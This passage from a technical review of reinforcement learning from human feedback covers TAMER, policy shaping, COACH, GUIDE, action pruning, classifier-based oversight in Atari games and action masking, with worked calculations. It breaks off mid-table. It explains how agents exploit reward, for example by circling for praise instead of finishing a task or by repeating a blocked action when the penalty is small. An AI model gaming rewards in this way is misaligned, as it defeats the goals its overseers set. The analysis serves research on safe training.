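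Researchers disagree about how to deal with such problems. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticize the common assumption that people give unbiased feedback and are rational apart from random errors. They call for more realistic models of people for designing and evaluating algorithms. Krening and Feigh doubt that better models would be enough. People react to the same agent in different ways, so researchers would need several simulated teachers that contradict one another. A program can also give signals that people could not or would not give, and it is unlikely to reproduce their frustration. Krening and Feigh recommend using simulations first and then testing with people.

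A simple simulated teacher may sometimes be adequate for measuring an agent's performance. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents advised by one person performed within 5% of agents advised by a program in three of five comparisons. The person's agents did better in one of the other two, and the program's agents did better in the other. But the study had only one human adviser, and we can't infer from similar performance whether other people would be willing to keep teaching.

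### Teaching with part of the map hidden

Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, asked whether the earlier findings about teachers' satisfaction held in a partly visible maze. The teachers saw the agent's view and an overhead view with part of the maze hidden, so they too had incomplete information. Twenty-four people taught agents to find a character in the maze, and 30 others did the same with water added. Entering the water ended the attempt with a penalty.

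The four versions of the agent were much like those in the follow-up study, and all took directions, this time from arrow keys. The one that obeyed with a probability of 60% again received poor ratings. The one that waited two seconds before obeying had been rated worst when the whole map was visible, but now its ratings were close to those of the agents that obeyed at once, and it caused the least frustration in the maze with water. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the pause gave teachers time to decide what to do next. However, the delayed agent took much longer to train in the maze with water.

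Nobody in these experiments taught by praise or criticism, so the experiments cannot show whether people still prefer giving directions when they see only part of the map. Criticism might work better with a partial view than it did in Radiation World, because a teacher who does not know the way can still judge a move after seeing where it led.

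## Better uses of good-or-bad feedback in games

In the kitchen game and on the sorting robot, the learning program used a person's praise or criticism directly as reward in the Q-learning update. Guidance may have looked good in those experiments partly because this is a poor way to use feedback. Researchers have since tried other ways, and in a few cases they kept the human signal fixed and changed only how the agent used it.

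### How praise can stop an agent from finishing

People who train agents tend to praise more than they criticize. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that this habit can trap an agent in a loop, which they call the "positive circuits" problem. It arises in tasks that end at a goal, when the agent weights future reward heavily.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.75 and the agent is one step from the goal. Finishing earns +1 and ends the attempt. The agent could instead repeat a loop of moves that its teacher rewards with an average of 0.5 per step. Repeating it forever is worth 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.75² × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.75) = 2. Since this is more than the +1 for finishing, an agent that maximizes reward will never finish.

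In general, a loop is worth more than a final +1 if it earns more than 1 − γ per step. This threshold is 0.25 at γ = 0.75 but only 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9, while researchers working with human reward had mostly chosen lower values, including 0.75 in both the kitchen game and the sorting task. Knox and Stone argue that positive circuits justify this choice. One apparent exception is a prosthetic arm trained with γ = 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13% of its value.

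The agent stays stuck in a loop only while the praise continues. A teacher who sees it circling can stop rewarding it, which is probably why nearly all the players in the first kitchen study succeeded even though 70% of their rewards were positive. The danger is greater when the agent learns from a stored model of the teacher's earlier praise, because the model keeps rewarding the circling.

Setting γ to 0 removes the problem, since the loop is then worth 0.5 and finishing is worth 1. Knox and Stone also tried letting the task continue after the goal. If the agent can go on earning 0.5 per step afterwards, finishing is worth 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5, which is more than the loop is worth. In their user studies, this change let agents with a high γ learn successfully from human reward. But the problem returned when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states close to its current one.

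### TAMER: predicting the teacher's score

Knox and Stone had already built an algorithm with γ = 0, called TAMER (Teaching Agents Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It spreads each score over the agent's last few actions to allow for human reaction time. It then fits a model that predicts how the teacher would score any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score.

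TAMER ignores environment reward. Nineteen people used it to train agents on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task. These agents did far better in the early episodes than agents learning from environment reward, many of which later overtook them. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) looked for the best way to combine human reward, which they described as rich in information but flawed, with environment reward, which they described as flawless but poor in information.

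### One set of judgements used in eight ways

They took two of the 19 finished models, one from a teacher near the middle of the group and one from the best teacher. They combined each with SARSA(λ), a close relative of Q-learning, in eight ways. The human data stayed the same, so any difference between the methods comes from how the agent used the data. Each method had at least 30 runs of 500 episodes.

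| How the agent uses the predicted human score | Total reward, compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
|---|---|
| Adds it to the Q-values, only when choosing an action | Best method with both teachers |
| Lets the model choose the action some of the time | Second best with both |
| Adds it to the environment reward | Better with both |
| Adds it to the Q-values when choosing and when updating | Better with both |
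| Uses it to set the starting Q-values | No consistent gain |
| Adds the change in the best predicted score between states to the reward | Little effect |
| Has an extra action, "do what the model prefers" | Better with the best teacher, much worse with the typical one |
| Receives it as an extra input | Worse with both |

In the best method, the agent takes the action with the highest value of Q(s,a) + w × H(s,a), where H is the predicted human score and w is a weight. The weight shrinks by 2% after every episode, so the teacher's mistakes affect the agent's choices less over time. Suppose two actions have Q-values of −100 and −101 and predicted scores of −0.5 and +0.5, and w is 10. The sums are −105 and −96, so the agent takes the second action. After 200 episodes, w has fallen to about 0.18, and if the Q-values are still the same, the agent takes the first action.

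This method uses the teacher's judgements of past actions to guide later ones. The teacher scores each action after the agent takes it, and a model of those scores then influences the agent's next choice without changing the update formula. Only the two methods that worked this way earned more reward over the whole of training than the TAMER agent trained by the best teacher.

Adding the score to the reward, the method most like the kitchen game's, also did reasonably well and improved final performance. But here the human contribution came from a model and faded over time, whereas Sophie's players sent their rewards directly and at full strength.

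The starting Q-values made a large difference. Most methods helped less when the values started at 0, well above what any policy could earn in this task. Every action the agent tried then lost value, so steering it towards good actions made those actions look worse than untried ones, as in the example of Sophie and the bowl. When the values started at about −120, a good action gained value when the agent took it. An experimenter who adds guidance to an agent with high starting values may therefore underestimate how much guidance can help.

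A single task is a narrow basis for ranking eight methods, especially as Knox and Stone reported each one at the best of several settings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested the four most successful methods on Mountain Car and on cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. On both tasks, the two methods that only steer the choice of action beat SARSA(λ) alone and TAMER alone, in total reward and in performance at the end of training. On cart pole, adding the score to the reward made no significant difference even at the best weight they tried. The human model for cart pole came from one of the researchers, so the ranking may not hold for less skilled teachers.

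In the same paper, one of them also taught agents while they learned from environment reward. The agents relied more on the human model in situations where they had recently been taught. Both steering methods did better on average than SARSA(λ) alone, but with three runs per condition the differences were not statistically significant.

The reward-only baseline in the kitchen experiments was therefore probably weaker than it needed to be. But nobody in these tests told the agent which action to take, so the tests cannot show whether good-or-bad feedback, used well, can work as well as telling the agent what to do.

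### Labels as evidence about an action

Policy shaping uses feedback to guide the agent's choice of action without predicting a score. Griffith and colleagues introduced it in 2013 with an algorithm called Advise, which treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether the action is correct.

Suppose the teacher labels actions correctly with probability C, and before any feedback the action is as likely to be right as wrong. Each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same factor. Opposite labels cancel, so only the surplus Δ of "right" over "wrong" matters, and the probability that the action is right is

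C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C = 0.5, the result is 0.5 whatever feedback the teacher gives. The judgements in the Mountain Car trial described earlier were only 48% correct, so an agent using this formula could have learned almost nothing from them.

The agent multiplies this probability by the one its Q-values alone would give the action, then rescales the results across all actions so that they add up to one. If four actions in a state look equally good, each starts with a 25% chance. Two "right" labels at C = 0.8 raise one action's chance to about 39%, while two "wrong" labels cut it to about 4%. Criticism therefore works much like a soft mask, making an action unlikely without ruling it out. Labels never enter the Q-values, so praise does not add up along a path and the agent collects no extra reward by going in circles.

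Krening and Feigh trained the feedback agent in their rescue game with policy shaping, which does not treat praise as reward. Treating praise as reward therefore cannot explain why spoken directions produced better results.

### Twenty-six people judge Pac-Man

Griffith and colleagues had tested the algorithm only with a simulated teacher. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested it with 26 people, who watched videos of a small Pac-Man game and pressed one key for a good action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move, which gave people time to respond and avoided much of the delay that had spoiled judgements in Mountain Car.

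Everyone judged the same moves, which the experimenters had recorded while playing. A simulated teacher that knew one always-winning policy also judged them, praising moves that matched the policy and criticizing the rest. Agents then learned from the game's reward and one teacher's labels, with C set to 0.7.

| Average score over 1,000 games | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
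| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The people's labels improved the score by 36 points on one board and 59 on the other, while the program's labels improved it by 18 on each. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the program to do better, but found that it often labeled moves as bad when they led to a win by a strategy other than its own, whereas people could approve of several good strategies. Tests with a simulated teacher can therefore understate the benefit of human feedback as well as overstate it.

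All the agents eventually learned to win, so the scores measure how fast they learned. The reported margins of error are too narrow to describe teachers in general, because the 30 learning runs from each person's labels are counted as separate results. The study also had no agent that used the same labels as reward, so it shows that people's judgements help under policy shaping, but not how much of the benefit comes from the algorithm.

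People gave no label for about 30% of moves. When Cederborg and colleagues had the agent treat silence as "good", it learned faster, even from people who had been told that silence would count as "bad". One explanation is that people naturally stay silent when they are satisfied. Another is that treating silence as approval may have pushed the agent towards the experimenters' way of playing, which was better than random. Consistent with this, calling every move in the experimenters' videos "good" also worked better than calling every move "bad". The same rule could do harm if the videos showed a beginner's moves.

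### Several teachers, some of them unreliable

Advise requires C to be set in advance and assumes a single teacher. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends it to a group of teachers, and the agent estimates each teacher's reliability from the group's labels. If a teacher with C = 0.9 says "right" and another with C = 0.6 says "wrong", the odds are 9 divided by 1.5, or 6 to 1, that the action is right. A teacher with C = 0.3 is also useful, because the agent can learn to treat her labels as evidence for the opposite.

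The agent also chooses to ask about the actions where it is least sure whether it picked the best one. Erskine and colleagues compared this with asking about random actions, using four simulated teachers with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. One task was to give simulated diabetes patients insulin to keep their blood glucose in a healthy range.

| | No feedback | Random questions | Questions about uncertain actions |
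|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, area under the learning curve | 547 | 632 | 661 |
| Glucose in range, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Glucose in range, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Glucose in range, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Between 71% and 80% of the improvement in glucose control came from having any feedback, and the rest came from asking better questions. Choosing which questions to ask made almost no difference in tasks with many good solutions. Erskine and colleagues suggest that in such tasks the agent is often unsure which of several acceptable actions to take, so an answer helps little.

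The agent did poorly when it assumed C = 0.8 and the teacher was less reliable than that, unless it could estimate C for itself. The simulated teachers made their mistakes independently, but real people often misjudge the same move. An algorithm that counts their agreement as independent evidence will be too confident.

### COACH: better or worse than usual

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a teacher judges an action the same way however well the agent is doing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route.

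People rated each step from −50 to 50. On average, they rated the first step of the third round +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well, so the same step earned praise when it was an improvement and criticism otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Both Q and V are defined for the agent's current policy, and V(s) is the return the agent can expect from following that policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +4 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −5 once the agent has learned to take the best. The best action's own advantage falls towards 0 as it becomes routine, so a teacher can stop praising it without having changed her opinion of it.

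COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) applies this idea by changing the policy directly. Praise makes recent actions more likely, criticism makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing. Advantages average to zero over the actions an agent usually takes, so a teacher whose feedback followed them would not keep praising an agent for circling.

The dog ratings fit this theory only roughly. Repeating an acceptable route is neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage is 0, yet people rated it −18.3. Returning to the acceptable route after good behaviour should have received the lowest rating, but its rating was not significantly different from that of repeating the route. People clearly took the dog's past behaviour into account, but they seem to have also compared its behaviour with the goal.

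One of the researchers also used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. Any praise strengthens an action under COACH, but under TAMER the robot could unlearn an action after being praised for it. The teacher rewarded the robot for staying still with many quick presses and later with a single one. The single press lowered the predicted score for staying still below the score for moving forward, so the robot drove off.

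This is a useful demonstration, but the teacher had helped design COACH and used training strategies that suited it. The robot experiment had no environment reward and no group taught with guidance, so it doesn't show how COACH compares with guidance.

### Fifty people and ten minutes of continuous feedback

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, went back to adding human reward to environment reward, but collected much more human reward. The teacher moves a mouse pointer up and down a scale while the agent plays. The program records a value at every step and shifts the values by one or two seconds to allow for the teacher's reaction time. Zhang and colleagues call this guidance, but it is human reward as this report uses the term.

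Fifty people with no training in the method taught agents to play three games: bowling, a search for treasure in a partly hidden maze, and a chase in which the agent had to catch a fleeing opponent. Each person taught for 10 minutes per game while a neural network learned to predict their ratings. The network's predictions then replaced the person's ratings for another 10 minutes of training.

In bowling, all the methods performed about equally. In the two maze games, agents with human feedback reached success rates up to 30% higher than agents using the same learning algorithm without it, and matched those agents' results in half the training time. They also beat an updated version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points on average across all 50 teachers. GUIDE's agents learned from both environment reward and human feedback, while that version of TAMER learned only from human feedback, so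 part of the lead comes from the extra information.

GUIDE uses γ = 0.99, which seems likely to encourage positive circuits. Its maze games may have avoided them because the agent loses 1 point at every step. Praise worth less than 1 still leaves a negative total for that step, so the agent gains by finishing early. The 15-second limit on each attempt may also have helped.

The evidence for the learned model that replaces the human teacher is weaker. Zhang and colleagues show that its ratings looked sensible on a few attempts it was not trained on, and that the agents kept improving after it replaced the teacher. But the agents might have kept improving on environment reward alone after 10 minutes of human feedback. A third group that stopped receiving human feedback and got no replacement would have shown how much the model added.

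GUIDE's results show that ordinary people can help by rating actions, even when the agent just adds their ratings to its reward. Frequent feedback, a correction for delay and a penalty for every step may matter as much as a clever way of combining the ratings with the reward.

### The same use with a different signal

Knox and Stone held the human signal fixed and varied how the agent used it. *CueLearner* does nearly the reverse, comparing three signals: a good-or-bad score, relative feedback such as "more to the left", and a demonstration of the right action. In each case, a neural network learned from the signal and then guided the agent's exploration, while the agent learned from environment reward. A program supplied all three signals.

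In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 relative labels cut the number of training steps by about a third. The same reduction took five times as many labels with good-or-bad scores. When a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal, 350 to 500 relative labels were enough, compared with almost ten times as many scores. Demonstrations did about as well as relative feedback in billiards, but the walking task needed only 50 to 100 of them, probably because heading straight for the goal usually works and is easy to copy.

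Richer signals therefore keep an advantage even when the agent also uses scores to steer its actions. The billiards result is close to what one would expect from the information in each label. The program called a shot "good" if its direction was within 5 degrees of the right one, which is true of only about 3% of random shots. A good-or-bad label therefore carries about 0.2 bits on average, while a "left" or "right" label carries about one bit, five times as much. In the walking task the margin was 20 degrees, and the same calculation gives a ratio of only about two, so something else must have contributed to the tenfold difference.

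In one test, the researchers gave relative feedback themselves, choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". They produced 500 labels in less than 40 minutes, and the resulting policy guided a real robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. They did not repeat the comparison with human scores. A person might call a near miss "good" or rate it 7 out of 10, and either answer could give the agent more information than the program's strict yes or no.

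## Removing bad actions by program: a paddle game and a taxi

Policy shaping makes a criticized action unlikely but still possible. When a single mistake would do serious harm, a teacher may want to rule the action out. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe a way to do this during training, analyse which actions a teacher with imperfect knowledge can safely remove, and test the method in two small games. The method combines restriction with scalar reward, because the agent receives a penalty each time it tries a forbidden action.

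### A program between the agent and the task

In Sophie's Kitchen, guidance was part of the agent's rule for choosing actions. Abel and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and place a program between it and the environment. The program receives every action the agent chooses and controls the states and rewards the agent receives. The teacher works only through this program and doesn't need to know how the agent learns, so the same program can serve a Q-learning agent or a neural network. But the agent cannot ask for help when it is uncertain, and the teacher cannot fit her advice to what the agent already knows.

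Their example is a grid with a goal worth +1, lava pits worth −200 and no reward elsewhere. Pruning works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action a in state s.
2. If the action is acceptable, the program passes it on, and the environment returns a new state and a reward as usual.
3. If the action leads into lava, the program passes nothing on. It sends the agent the same state s again, with a reward of −200 or lower.
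4. The agent chooses again, until it picks an acceptable action.
5. The program stores the blocked action with its state, so that it can block the same move next time without the teacher.

The agent can't tell that anyone has intervened, because the result looks the same as bumping into a wall and losing 200 points. As with any penalty for errors, a Q-learning agent will then avoid the action except when it explores at random, so the block has to stay in place.

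If the penalty for a blocked action is too small, the agent can learn to repeat that action forever. Doing so earns it a total discounted reward of r/(1 − γ), where r is the penalty and γ is the discount factor. With r = −0.01 and γ = 0.9, the total is −0.1. If the best way of doing the task has a value of −10, because every move has a negative reward, the agent does better by repeating the blocked action. To prevent this, r must be lower than (1 − γ) times the value of the best allowed policy from that state, which is −1 in this example. The 200-point penalty in the lava grid easily meets this condition.

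### Which actions can a teacher safely remove?

In most tasks, a teacher has only a rough idea of how good each action is. Abel and colleagues represent her knowledge as a table of estimated Q-values, Q_H(s,a), and assume that each estimate is within β of the true value, Q*(s,a). Their rule keeps every action whose estimate is within 2β of the teacher's highest estimate in that state and removes the rest. It never removes the best action, and every action it keeps has a true value within 4β of the best action's.

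To prove the first property, let a* be the best action in state s and b the action that the teacher rates highest. Then

Q_H(s,a*) ≥ Q*(s,a*) − β ≥ Q*(s,b) − β ≥ Q_H(s,b) − 2β

The first and last steps hold because the teacher's error is at most β, and the middle step holds because a* is at least as good as b. The teacher's estimate for the best action is therefore within 2β of her highest estimate, so the rule keeps that action.

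For the second property, let a be any action that the rule keeps. Then

Q*(s,a) ≥ Q_H(s,a) − β ≥ Q_H(s,b) − 3β ≥ Q_H(s,a*) − 3β ≥ Q*(s,a*) − 4β

The second step is the rule, and the third holds because the teacher rates no action higher than b. The first and fourth again use the limit on her errors.

Here is an example with β = 1. The teacher's highest estimate is 9.5, so the threshold is 7.5.

| Action | True value | Teacher's estimate | Range the true value must lie in | Result |
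|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 8 to 10 | Kept |
| Second | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 to 10.5 | Kept |
| Third | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 to 6.5 | Removed |

The rule removes an action only when its whole range lies below the range of the teacher's favourite. This teacher ranks the first two actions in the wrong order. If she had told the agent which action to take, she would have chosen the second, and the agent would have earned 1.5 points less. Pruning leaves both actions available, so the agent can learn from environment reward which is better.

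A stricter threshold could remove the best action. If two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, the teacher could rate them 9 and 10.9, which puts the best action 1.9 below the other. The 4β limit cannot be lowered either. If the true values are 10 and 6 and the estimates are 9 and 7, the threshold is 7, so the rule keeps an action exactly 4 points worse than the best.

The rule removes more actions when β is small relative to the differences between their values. If the teacher in the table could guarantee her estimates only to within 2 points, the threshold would fall to 5.5 and all three actions would stay. The differences are much larger in the lava grid, where safe moves are worth between 0 and 1 and stepping into lava is at least 199 points worse than the best safe move. A teacher could be wrong by 49 points about every action there and the rule would still remove every step into lava, although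 her estimates would be useless for finding the goal. Very rough estimates can therefore be enough to prevent disasters, but speeding up ordinary learning requires much more accurate ones.

The idea of discarding actions that cannot be the best is much older. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) traces it to MacQueen's 1966 work on planning in tasks whose rules are fully known, and extends it to agents that have to learn the rules. In one of the paper's algorithms, the agent tries several options repeatedly and drops an option once its average reward is at least two error margins below the highest average. This is almost the same as the teacher's rule, but the agent's error margin shrinks as it gathers data, so with high probability only the best option remains. A teacher's β stays fixed, so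 the agent has to choose between actions of similar value itself.

The teacher also has to know β. Singh and Yee note in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that in practice nobody can compute this kind of error directly, because doing so requires the optimal values. If the teacher overestimates her accuracy, the rule may permanently remove the best action.

### Does the whole policy stay within 4β of the best?

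Abel and colleagues also state a stronger result, that the value of the agent's policy is never more than 4β below that of the best policy during training. Their proof does not establish this, because it limits only the loss from a single action. Q*(s,a) assumes perfect choices after that action, but an agent that is still learning may follow one poor action with another.

The problem appears even in a task with one state and two actions. Both actions lead back to the same state, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. Always taking the better action is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. Taking the worse action once and the better one from then on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 40 = 36. A teacher with β = 1 could rate the two actions 39 and 37, and the rule would keep both. An agent that always takes the worse action then earns 0, which is 40 below the best policy instead of 4.

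The correct limit follows from a short argument. Let L be the largest loss that the agent's policy suffers from any starting state. The first action costs the agent at most 4β, and whatever it does afterwards costs at most L more, discounted by one step. So L ≤ 4β + γL, which gives

L ≤ 4β/(1 − γ)

For β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 40, which equals the loss in the example, so no smaller limit holds in general. At γ = 0.99, it rises to 400.

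Singh and Yee apply the same reasoning to an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are off by at most ε, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a closely related limit, which multiplies the error by up to 198 at γ = 0.99, and calls it "pessimistic but finite". Actual losses are usually much smaller, because an agent reaches the limit only if it makes the worst permitted choice at every step.

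An agent that always took the teacher's top-rated action could therefore lose at most 20 points in the example's setting, half the limit for an agent that chooses freely among the actions left after pruning. But the obedient agent would go on losing them. The other agent still has the best action available in every state, and Q-learning will find the best policy under the usual conditions, provided the penalty for blocked actions is large enough. Until then, it can lose at most 40 points.

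### A paddle with a speed limit

In both games a program written in advance, not a person, decided which actions to block, so the experiments don't measure teacher effort. Abel and colleagues explain that a human teacher would have had an enormous amount to do and could have slowed training too much. The experiments also test blocking but not the 2β rule, because neither used a teacher with approximate Q-values.

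The first game was Catcher, a simplified version of Pong in which the agent moves a paddle. Catcher has no catastrophic actions, so Abel and colleagues added a large negative reward for exceeding a speed limit. The agents learned with Trust Region Policy Optimization, an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy in small steps. A program blocked any action that would break the limit for one group of agents, while those in the other group could break it and received the penalty when they did. The results are averages over 16 runs, each lasting 400,000 actions.

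The agents without pruning had a total return about five times worse over training than the agents with it. Most of the difference arose early, while they were still learning to keep the paddle slow. By the end they performed almost as well as the agents with pruning. Pruning therefore prevented failures during learning but made little difference to the final policy's reward.

The factor of five depends partly on the penalty that Abel and colleagues chose. Only the unprotected agents could break the limit, so a larger penalty for the same violations would have worsened only their total. A count of violations would have been easier to interpret. The comparison is still more informative than most of the guidance experiments because both groups could learn from a penalty for speeding, so the difference between them comes mainly from the block.

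Abel and colleagues also wanted to know whether blocking would confuse the agent, since a paddle that should have moved appears to stay still. They saw no sign of this in the learning curves. But they do not report a final test with the block switched off, so it is unclear whether the protected agents had learned to respect the limit or still relied on the program to enforce it.

### A taxi that cannot drop its passenger in the wrong place

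The second experiment used pruning to speed up learning. In Taxi, the agent drives to a passenger, picks him up, takes him to his destination and drops him off. Abel and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid with the taxi at (1,1), the passenger at (4,3) and the destination at (2,2). With no walls in the way, the shortest solution takes ten actions, eight of them moves.

The program removed only attempts to drop the passenger anywhere but at his destination. When the taxi tried this, the program left the agent in its current state and gave it a reward of −0.01. The rule cannot remove a useful action, because leaving the passenger somewhere else never helps.

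Pruning also makes the task much smaller. If the taxi can leave the passenger on any square, there are 99 wrong squares where he might be waiting and 100 squares where the taxi might be, which makes 9,900 situations. Another 100 have the passenger in the taxi. With pruning, he can only be at his starting point, in the taxi or at his destination, which reduces the total from 10,000 situations to about 200.

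Pruning raised the total reward of a Q-learning agent (with ε = 0.2) and helped an R-MAX agent far more, allowing it to solve the task after a small number of episodes. R-MAX builds a model of the task and assumes that any action it has not tried often enough will earn the highest possible reward. Without pruning, this assumption gives it an incentive to explore thousands of situations in which the passenger is stranded. A Q-learning agent has no such incentive and spends less time on them. The benefit of removing the same action can therefore differ greatly between learning algorithms, even though the program that removes it needs no knowledge of the algorithm.

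Dietterich introduced Taxi in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, with a 5-by-5 grid, six actions and a 10-point penalty for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. Abel and colleagues mention no comparable penalty for their unassisted taxi. As in the seven-action example, pruning might have shown less benefit if the baseline agent had been penalized for its errors.

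### Why blocking still needs the task's own reward

In both games the agent learned from environment reward as well as from the penalties. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removed the environment reward. Its agent receives −1 for an action that makes the teacher intervene and 0 for everything else, and it learns to avoid interventions. The teacher may also take over for a few steps, but her corrections don't have to be good. Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it perfectly. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has noticed a real danger, but a car should learn to avoid such situations rather than to brake that late. On average, their agents performed two to three times as well as the best imitation method tested. Imitation methods copy the teacher's corrections.

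This works only if interventions reveal enough about the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied a simulated expert who stops the agent when the value of its action is more than B below that of the best action. The rule resembles the 2β rule, but it uses Q-values from a trained expert policy. When B is small, nearly every policy that avoids being stopped is good, but as B gets large, many poor policies avoid it too, and RLIF does worse.

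In another experiment, an expert stopped a simulated lunar lander only when it was descending too fast near the ground. The RLIF agent learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. A second method, RIFT, penalized interventions in the same way but kept the agent close to a policy it had learned beforehand, and its lander touched down. The earlier policy supplied the information about the goal that the interventions lacked. In the taxi experiment, environment reward supplies that information. A taxi that drove around forever with its passenger on board would never trigger a block, so the penalties alone would give it no reason to deliver him.

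### Replacing the teacher with a classifier

In a small grid, the teacher can stop watching once the program has stored every dangerous action. A game with images or continuous speeds has too many states for such a list. Abel and colleagues suggest recording each action along with whether the teacher blocked it, then training a classifier on these examples to recognize dangerous actions. If it does well on examples it has not seen, it takes over from her. They did not try this with a person, but they give three reasons why it may be hard to scale:

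- The teacher may have to watch for a very long time before there are enough examples. She could add artificial ones, for instance by slightly altering real states.
- Some dangers need an early response. A slow car can brake at the last second, but a fast one cannot, so the teacher must recognize the danger well before the crash.
- The classifier must catch every catastrophic action. This is difficult because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and the classifier then has to judge situations unlike those it was trained on.

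Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested the proposal with real people in three Atari games. Two of the researchers watched each game, slowed down, and blocked catastrophic actions for about 4.5 hours. A trained classifier then took over for 12 to 24 hours. The researchers defined the catastrophes themselves, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong or shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. All of these could be avoided at the last moment, so there was no need to recognize danger early.

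Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the classifier, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the classifier greatly reduced deaths but did not prevent them all; even a classifier that stopped 99.9% of 10,000 attempts would let ten through.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalties but were not blocked after the teacher left. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped having them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids a danger stops seeing examples of it, and further training gradually overwrites what its network learned about the danger. Even a protected agent that had mastered Pong attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. The attempts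 stopped when the researchers switched off further learning and random choice of actions. A penalty may therefore teach a neural network to avoid an action, but not reliably, so the block has to remain after training seems complete.

The penalty also lengthens the teacher's job, because an agent that quickly learns to avoid danger produces few examples for the classifier. Saunders and colleagues estimate the teacher's time by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge is at least a year, because an agent might need 100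 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from.

In Space Invaders, after the teacher blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and so rarely came near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimate that waiting for the agent to approach the other barriers would have taken 70 hours. They instead started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. Deliberately showing the teacher dangerous situations may save more of her time than making the classifier learn from fewer examples.

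More recent work on robots gives more of the teacher's job to a model. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect when a robot arm has stopped making progress, rather than when it is in danger, and to supply the corrective movement itself. Across five tasks, a person controlled 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% under a method that relied on a person for every correction. The trained robots succeeded in 88 of 100 test runs, up from 81 with the other method, but this difference could be due to chance. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, also lets the model decide when to return control to the robot's policy, though a person still stands by to take over if safety requires it.

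## Blocking moves compared with penalising them: a card game, a strategy game and chess

In the paddle game, a program blocked each forbidden action and also penalized the agent for choosing it. A designer who knows in advance which moves are bad could instead either block them or allow them and penalize the agent for choosing them. Several studies compare these two uses of the same rules, which people wrote before training began. Most of the rules identify invalid actions, which the game does not permit in the current state.

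### How a mask works in a policy network

In these studies, the policy is a neural network that gives every action a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To forbid an action, the program replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. The action's probability falls to almost zero, and the other probabilities rise by the same factor.

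Suppose a network gives four actions probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the third action is invalid. The mask sets its probability to zero and divides the others by 0.8. After each action, the training algorithm adjusts the scores. The table shows the adjustments before the algorithm multiplies them by the learning rate.

| | First | Second | Third (invalid) | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
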